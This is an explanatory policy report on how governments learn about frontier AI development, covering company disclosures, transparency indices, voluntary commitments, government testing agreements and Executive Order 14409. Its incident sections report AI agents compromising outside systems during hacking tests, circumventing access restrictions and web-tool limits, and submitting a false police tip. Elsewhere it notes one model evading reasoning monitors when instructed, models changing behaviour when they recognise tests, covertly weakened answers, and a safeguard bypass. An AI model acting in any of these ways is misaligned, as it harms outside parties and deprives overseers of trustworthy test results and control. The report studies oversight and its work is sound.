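# What governments know about who trains the most capable AI models and who can use them

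## What a government would need to know, and why companies know it first

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text, images and other data and can do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing software or operating a computer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train frontier models. The company or other body that trains a model is its developer.

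The US government learned about earlier technologies by helping to fund and develop them. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that frontier AI is different because private companies hold critical information about what it can do. How a company makes a model determines what that information is and when it first exists.

### From the plan to the public

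Before training starts, a company has chosen the dates, data centre and dataset, forecast how capable the model will be, and decided who will test it and for how many weeks. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists these items and notes that companies already have all of them, since nobody starts such an expensive project without this preparation. A firm that rents out computers may know that a customer has booked a great many of them, while a government may know nothing about the plans.

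The main training run, called pre-training, comes next. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a very large file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

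Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 FLOP in about nine and a half months. Governments have used both figures as compute thresholds, above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

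*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why regulators liked this measure. Very large runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so officials can keep track of the few companies able to attempt them. Researchers have also found "scaling laws", statistical regularities that link compute and data to performance. Anyone who knows how much of each went into a run can therefore roughly forecast the model's performance, and the developer knows those amounts exactly.

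Pre-training yields a raw model that developers then refine in post-training. They train it on examples from a particular field, or use reinforcement learning, in which they have it attempt tasks and reward good results. Earlier gains in ability came mostly from bigger pre-training runs, but more now come from post-training and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Caputo worries that a compute threshold may therefore miss the source of a model's abilities.

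The later stages overlap, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after AI agents taking a hacking test compromised systems outside the company, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. Astra was not involved. On 7 August OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Some Astra training was still going on eleven days later, when the company described these events in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The federal government heard about the resulting delay to Astra's release because OpenAI chose to mention it. A White House official told Axios that the company "voluntarily informed the administration"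 (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Companies also use models internally before they sell them, to write code, generate training data or help build the next model. Anthropic's staff were making wide use of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, while the company was still developing it, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* From internal use, a company learns which tasks the model does, how long it runs without supervision and what goes wrong. OpenAI made an alignment test (a test of whether the model behaves as its makers intend) a condition of using Astra internally, so it also holds a record of that decision.

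Outsiders first get access to a model through a limited release. OpenAI gave a small group access to Astra at the start of September. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in a cybersecurity programme, and OpenAI declined to name the organisations. On 3 September the company released the model more widely and published a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. One card can cover more than one kind of access. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to general use, also covers the same model with looser safeguards, which is available only to vetted users.

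OpenAI was fairly open about Astra, and the public knew of the critical finding almost four weeks before release. But nearly the whole chronology comes from the company's own announcements. If it had said nothing in August, outsiders would have had little reason to suspect that anything had happened.

### Four questions

A government that wanted to follow a model through these stages would need answers to four questions:

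1. Who is training a frontier model, and with what resources?
2. What can the model do?
3. What did safety tests find?
4. Who can use the model, and who holds its weights?

Once a company settles its plan, it knows that it will train a model and what it will use to do so. The model's abilities are harder to know, because the company has only a forecast before training and an estimate, which may be poor, afterwards. OpenAI was best placed to judge Astra, and its first public position was that it "cannot rule out" critical abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world. A developer therefore knows far more about its model than a government does, but its knowledge is incomplete.

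A government needs to ask about safety findings separately because a list of abilities leaves them out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, reported that the model respected security limits better than its predecessor. It also reported that Astra sometimes evaded the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to. An official who knew only that Astra was good at hacking would have missed both results.

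Access to a model can mean using it or holding its weights. A customer normally sends requests to the developer's computers, where the developer can filter them, keep records and close the account. Someone who has the weights can run the model elsewhere, without those controls. CSET warns that the Chinese Communist Party could quickly adapt stolen American models for its own purposes.

### Why companies hold the answers

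Companies know first largely because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that costs have grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Independent researchers cannot afford to repeat a run to check the result. The developer also owns or rents the computers, employs most of the testers and decides which findings to write up.

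Governments also know less because companies keep information secret, sometimes for good reason. Belfield points out that training dates could alert rivals to a coming release, that compute figures hint at costs, and that a detailed account of security measures would help a thief. Secrecy can also hide things a company would find awkward, such as copyrighted material in the training data. Belfield proposes that companies publish a little and give the rest to their home governments in confidence. That would address most of the commercial objection if governments can keep the information secret, though the collected files would themselves be worth stealing.

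Models in internal use are the hardest to see. When a product is on the market, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart, whether or not its maker cooperates. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that an internal model produces no such evidence, so regulators cannot independently determine which internal models exist, what they can do or how staff use them. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where US government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans before testing begins. They also point out that oversight depends on information that only oversight could compel. Researchers are no better placed than officials, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal use, labels part of its account speculative because outsiders have so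 little insight.

### Three ways of finding out

A government can learn the answers in three ways. A developer can volunteer them, as OpenAI did with the Astra delay. A law can require developers to disclose them and penalize those that refuse. Or officials can infer them from outside by reading published research, studying satellite images of power plants beside data centres, or testing products that anyone can buy. Whistleblowing doesn't fit neatly into these categories because an employee volunteers the information without the company's agreement.

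The early case for government visibility into AI relied mostly on inference. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that facial recognition and faked video had caught governments off guard even though researchers had worked openly on both for years. They wrote that officials learned about AI by consulting experts occasionally, which was too slow. They wanted permanent teams inside government to track scores on standard tests, count research papers, estimate the compute behind published results and examine systems already on sale. One model for this was a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. Without such teams, they predicted, companies would keep surprising policymakers,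 and "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking" would follow.

Their proposal would have given governments the same access as an ordinary customer, plus some confidential exchange about security threats. It explicitly did not include access to companies' internal secrets. That was reasonable in 2021, because so much of the field published its work. It works badly for frontier models now, because a team that monitors papers and products can't examine a model until it is on sale or described in a paper, and by then the company may have been testing and using it for months.

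Two years later Whittlestone and 23 co-authors, several of them employees of AI companies, asked for more in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. It concedes that this definition is too imprecise for a statute and suggests a very large amount of compute as a first filter. Its argument for looking inside companies starts from three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning during development, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and abilities spread fast. In early 2023, for example, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMa model with approved researchers, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. If serious risks can arise before release, a regulator needs to start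 looking before then to catch them in time.

Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted voluntary or compulsory disclosure schemes, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. They thought self-regulation would probably fall short, but they would have reserved licences for the most dangerous activities. Their disagreement with the 2021 proposal is about where the important facts are. A government with analysts can gather public facts, but it needs a company's cooperation or a legal power to obtain facts in the company's files.

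*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that developers enter their models in a government record, said that "governments must rely on what information AI developers volunteer to share". This was slightly too strong even then. Belfield counts the 2023 US executive order among the existing requirements to share information before training, and President Trump did not revoke it until January 2025.

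Newer laws have since made more of the statement out of date. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. California's governor signed SB 53, a frontier AI law, that September, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. Both state laws cover internal use. But companies that must disclose information can still be left largely to decide what to include. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies what developers should reveal about the models they use internally. *The Closing Window* (2026) still warns that, if governments lack visibility, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. How realistic that is now depends on the country and, within the United States, on the state.

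### What governments want the information for

Most of what a government needs to know about a training run is of little use if it arrives on release day, especially for preparing defences. Belfield suggests that notice before training would let cyber agencies protect the data centre from spies, let public testing bodies keep staff free for when the run ends, and give police and schools time to get ready. Officials can also check the company's figures against one another. Training time, compute and dataset size should all roughly fit the ability the company predicts, and if they do not, officials know what to ask about.

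Enforcing existing law requires less detail, but a regulator must at least know whom to pursue. McKernon and colleagues draw a comparison with ordinary company registration, which requires each company to name an agent who can receive legal papers. Kwon and Casper found that a federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials demand code, data and weights, but officials would already have to know which companies to investigate.

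An incident raises all four questions at once. If a model helps someone attack a hospital network, officials need to find out quickly which model it was, whether its developer had seen the problem in testing, and who else has access. CSET expects that an emergency starting with AI could spread across several sectors, so the answers would have to reach many agencies, some of which have never dealt with an AI company.

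Writing proportionate rules is the least urgent use of this information and perhaps the most valuable to the companies. Belfield fears that if governments learn of new models only from corporate blog posts, they may overreact and restrict the wrong things. A legislature that knows which companies train frontier models, and roughly what their tests find, can impose duties on only those companies. Summaries several months old would often be enough for that.

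## What companies publish by choice, and what they leave out

Companies already publish some of what a legislature would need. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. Several also publish a safety framework, which states which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. The "critical" level of hacking ability that delayed GPT-6 Astra is a threshold from such a framework. State laws now require some of these documents, but companies began writing them voluntarily.

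### Cards, frameworks and promises

Customers can learn things from a system card that they would struggle to discover by using the product. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 openly passed some requests about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. For another group of requests, which Anthropic expected to make up about 0.03% of traffic, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Critics objected strongly to this practice, which Anthropic itself had disclosed in the system card.

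Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover models that the public cannot use. Outsiders have few other ways to learn who uses these models and how they behave. In an April 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that its staff were using Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, and that "certain customers" had access through a limited preview. It had also seen the model, while trying to finish a task, take actions the company did not intend.

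Governments have tried to turn these habits into promises. In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and nine more companies signed over the following year. They promised, among other things, to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits and to share information about risks with governments and one another. The commitments at first covered only models more powerful than any then released, but in September 2023 the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which centre on safety frameworks.

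In February 2025 the G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. Companies fill in a standard template on how they identify risks, test models, handle incidents and assign responsibility. According to *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, 20 organisations in seven countries have done so. The common format makes their answers easier to compare. But the template mostly concerns company procedures, so an official could read all 20 reports without learning which models were in training. The article recommends adding material on AI agents and on threats to the security of models. The security material would help an official judge how safe the weights are from theft.

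### How much companies disclose

Since 2023 a group of university researchers has published an index that scores companies on how much they reveal about their foundation models, a term that means nearly the same as general-purpose models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data and compute, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports. The researchers had to compile reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

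The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average overstates how open frontier developers are, because the three best scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and do not train the most capable models. The other ten companies average about 30.

Training data, training compute and usage data are among the topics that companies disclose least, so an official would learn little from their publications about what resources went into a model, or who uses it and for what. But companies usually do publish the results of capability and safety tests, though often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

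The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Part of this swing comes from changes in method. In 2024 the researchers required companies to submit reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. In 2025 they rewrote many of the indicators, added companies they had not scored before, and scored almost half the companies without submissions from them. A company could therefore lose points without becoming more secretive.

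Changes in method explain only part of the fall, however. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores dropped: Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. The clearest evidence that companies are disclosing less comes from AI21 Labs, despite its being one of the best scorers. In 2024 it disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model and gave estimates of energy use and carbon emissions, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a decline in transparency in 2025, and says that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

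The Index covers models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, and system cards have since taken on harder questions. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic published in November 2026, addresses evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. Anthropic inspected the model's internal activity during automated behaviour tests. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

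Anthropic was candid to publish this, and few outsiders could have measured it. But the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the safety results are too optimistic. An official who read the card would know the results and have good reason to doubt them, but would not know how large a correction to make.

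### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

The Index measures openness in general. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues, measures whether companies kept specific promises. Two members of the team also worked on the Index. They turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each using the White House's own wording. A company earned a point if its public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

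The 16 companies averaged 53.3%, or 54% according to the abstract. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, test their models directly.

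Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's average for this commitment is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but only the lower figure fits the company scores. The five companies that scored above zero each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average cannot exceed about 21%.

These numbers measure public evidence and may be a poor guide to what companies did. Apart from the promise of public reporting, the commitments didn't require companies to publish proof. A company that briefed officials privately without disclosing it would have scored zero for sharing information with government. The study is therefore weak evidence of what the US government knew, but much better evidence that outsiders couldn't check whether companies kept their promises, because the White House created no way to monitor compliance. The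 researchers also couldn't tell whether signing had changed what companies did or whether companies were getting credit for things they would have done anyway.

Wang and colleagues wanted companies to publish an account of what they had done, perhaps six months after making a promise. Anthropic now has a public page of this sort, which lists CAISI, the UK's AISI and the non-profit METR among the outside bodies that have tested its models. Officials can at least check such a page with the testers.

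### Why companies hold things back

Companies most readily cite competition as their reason for withholding information. Developers used to publish a large model's compute and design when they released it. Mulani and Whittlestone recount in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that OpenAI declined to do this for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety.

Legal risk is probably a major reason companies disclose so little about their training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion, and a published list of sources could help future plaintiffs. Test results can also create legal risk. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that some companies might avoid tests that could reveal a danger if they had to share the results. They suggested that officials give assurances about how they would use the information, possibly including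 some protection from liability.

Security is a better reason for withholding information in some cases than in others. At least one company had documented each of the weight-security practices that Wang and colleagues looked for, including a programme to detect insider threats, so the other companies could probably reveal more than they do.

Finally, companies lose very little by staying silent. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and all five landed in the middle of the Index. They suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Anthropic submitted a report for the 2024 edition but not for 2025, and its score fell by only five points. IBM scored 95, which shows how much a company can disclose if it wants to, although IBM has fewer frontier secrets to protect.

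### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed cases in which Claude had done things on real websites that nobody intended. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

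Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the hacking incidents it had reported on 30 July and 9 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), in the incidents reported in July, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The public therefore also learned about an unreleased model from the announcement.

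One of the October cases soon drew more attention than the rest. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise that required it to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips, and Claude filled in the form as though it might have information about a killing. The site's filter marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police did not know an AI had sent it until the company told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

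Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), or on 8 October according to Landymore. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

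Going by the earlier date, the police waited 81 days. For the first 72, Anthropic did not know about the incident either. A law requiring the company to report incidents promptly could have shortened only the last nine days. To shorten the rest, Anthropic would have had to watch its own tests more closely. Any disclosure rule has this limit, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

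The case also shows why voluntary reports are useful. The police had the tip in their records but could not have traced its source, and would probably never have known it without Anthropic's review. Other companies have made similar disclosures. In September, OpenAI published six reports of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models.

But Anthropic controlled what the public learned. It withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, and the company says it notified every agency involved and briefed the White House on the government cases. Federal officials may therefore know much more than the public. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the episode prompted a White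 House directive to AI companies to secure their systems, but Fortune's account mentions only the briefing.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months, and it now wants to issue separate reports on model behaviour more often. This schedule is more regular than anything the White House commitments required, but the company set it for itself and could drop it.

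### Two plans for regular reporting

In a 2023 proposal for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Mulani and Whittlestone suggested a voluntary pilot in which companies would send "training run reports" to the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Three leading companies had just promised the government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone thought this alone would not give officials enough warning.

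A company would file the first version before training began, ideally at least a month ahead. It would update the report during training, at least a month before release, and again after release. Each version would cover the compute, the number and type of chips, the location and owner of the data centre, and the results of tests for useful and dangerous abilities. A policy manager and two technical experts could run the pilot. The team was kept small partly because the files would be sensitive and fewer readers would reduce the risk of a leak.

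Mulani and Whittlestone argued that access to a finished model could not replace these reports. Officials might lack the skill to run some of the tests. They could not discover facts such as training compute by using the model, and they would get access only after training had ended. From the reports, the government would have learned who was training a frontier model and much of what the company knew about the model's abilities and safety, but less about who could use it.

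*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses on who should receive which information. Under its plan, only governments would see details of current and upcoming training runs, planned applications and usage statistics. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, descriptions of safeguards and reports of incidents, including near misses. To discourage free-riding, a developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own.

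Safety information is hard to separate from commercial secrets. Kolt and colleagues admit that a technique for making a model behave as intended can also make it more capable, so it is unclear whether rivals should see it. They also say that any government body receiving the files would need strong information security, technical skill, the authority to act and enough independence to be impartial. They suggest sending some reports to specialist agencies, such as those for cybersecurity or biosecurity, so that no single office has to handle everything.

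No government appears to have adopted either plan as written. Britain built its approach around testing models by agreement, which Mulani and Whittlestone had considered insufficient alone. In the United States, Kolt and colleagues had hoped to add detail to the 2023 executive order, now no longer in force, which told developers to report on training and weights but did not specify exactly what the reports should contain. Some companies do share information with each other. Wang and colleagues credited seven of the 16 White House signatories with belonging to a forum that exchanges information on risks, mostly the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic's October disclosure resembles the near-miss reports that Kolt and colleagues wanted, but Anthropic alone decided when to send it and what to include.

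## Government testing by agreement

Officials who can run a model themselves can check some of its developer's claims rather than take them all on trust. Two public bodies do this for the leading American models: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both depend on developers to provide the models.

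CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

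### From agreement to results

The process starts with a memorandum of understanding between the agency and a company. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024. These memoranda gave the agency access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had updated their memoranda, as a spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The memoranda are not contracts, and a company can withdraw at any time, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*.

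The developer then supplies a version of the model, often with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons would also refuse a tester's questions, so the tester would learn how well the refusals work but little about what information the model could provide. With the safeguards off, officials can see what a criminal could get from the model by bypassing them, or what a spy could get by stealing the weights. NIST did not say whether testers receive a copy of the weights or send requests to the developer's computers.

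It is also unclear how long testers get. NIST announced the agreements without giving a minimum period, and an executive order of June 2026 sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a review could be too short to find the risks.

CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The Next Web reports that testers also look for autonomous behaviour that people might struggle to control. CAISI leads the government's unclassified tests, though the agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Some of the methods are still being developed, and in November CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven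 Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Government testers also have no obvious way to avoid a problem Anthropic found in Claude Mythos 5.2, which often recognised that it was being tested, which affected its choices.

Few people see the results. The developer gets feedback, which it may use to improve the model. Evaluators from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they share their views through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Officials therefore knew things about those models that the public did not. NIST announced the total but did not name the models or say what the testers had found.

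CAISI's public reports, already occasional, have become rarer. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying reporting by The Wall Street Journal, adds that officials expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing results inside government. CAISI's page nonetheless lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and the November guidance is also public. Neither would help an outsider learn what CAISI had found in an American model.

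Britain founded AISI in 2023, and leading companies have since let it test models before release, also voluntarily. It evaluates what models can do and how people might misuse them. When the US institute signed its first agreements, it planned to suggest safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI "in close collaboration with" its British counterpart.

### What the testers do not learn

The most important gap is that companies can choose not to submit a model. CAISI has no subpoena power and no authority to delay a release. The Next Web observed in May that a company could discover a dangerous ability, decline to submit the model and release it anyway. CAISI might not know about the ability, because the process begins only when a company offers a model.

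Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies with agreements in May, although the Center for American Progress, a think tank, counts both among the American companies developing frontier models. Chinese companies have no agreements either. CAISI was able to test Z.ai's GLM-5.2 without one, but only after Z.ai released the model's weights.

Officials can also learn only some of what they want to know from a test. It can show that a model writes working attack code, but, as Mulani and Whittlestone point out, officials cannot work out a model's training compute by using it. Nor can they see how the company's staff use the model, who else has a copy, or what the company will train next. They could ask the company, and the Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the new federal review to face more searching questions about a model's design, its training data and the developer's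 own attempts to break it. But companies can choose how fully to answer.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after NIST announced the three new agreements. The order is mostly about cybersecurity, and it came after Anthropic revealed in April that Claude Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers frontier models. Under that section, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, had 60 days to set up a system for reviewing these models. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

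The agencies' first task was to create a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

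Their second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it a developer can do three things:

1. It can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the company's secrets and guard against theft and leaks by insiders.
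3. It can work with the government to choose those partners, for whom the order sets no selection criteria.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Unlike the reporting rule in Biden's 2023 order, section 3 does not require companies to disclose anything.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often say, so the government could see a model well before ordinary customers do. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a company that offered two days' access would still be within the terms of the order. The order covers models based only on their skill at hacking. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen, and CAISI would receive such a model only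 if the company provided it under a separate agreement.

A secret threshold also means that a developer has to ask the government whether its model crosses it. De Mooy thinks the government could publish a rough threshold and keep the detailed tests classified. It did this for decades with encryption software, when export rules named the key length that triggered controls. A published threshold would also let outsiders judge whether the government was reviewing the models it should.

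The disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 of the Federal Register text preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, and rules out any right that a company could enforce against the government in court. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a power unrelated to section 3.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

On 12 June the department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The bureau administers export controls, which normally limit the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time,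 so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do hacking tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things and that cyber defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico that the government had acted only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. The government did not disclose a specific threat, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

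Commerce already had a testing agreement with Anthropic, yet the finding that led to the shutdown came from another company. This shows that officials can learn something important about a model from a third party after its release, even when they have an agreement with its developer. Nobody outside knows what CAISI's testers examined or reported, so it's unclear whether they missed the flaw.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that only approved US organisations would have Mythos 5. These commitments gave the government a new source of information. It is hard to call this disclosure voluntary, because Anthropic made the promises while its best products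 were offline. But no statute required them, and they bind only Anthropic.

During those talks, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. The White House asked it to limit the release to a small number of partners because of the model's advanced abilities. A source told CNN's Hadas Gold that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the limited release was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

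OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. Altman publicly called it "bad news" and made clear that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. CNN's source described them as "government-approved", which means the government had a veto. OpenAI announced only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it sent a list for information. By mid-July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official denied that the government approves releases at all, according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks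 Control*.

### A finished framework that stayed secret

The framework was due on 1 August, and within days an official confirmed that it was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August the White House showed it to selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The White House had no plans to show the framework to anyone else (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Officials still told the companies that they would hold a public event later that month to promote it (Semafor, 2026, *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*).

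The press has reported a few of its terms. Companies can submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, for government review under agreed security conditions. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The text explicitly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

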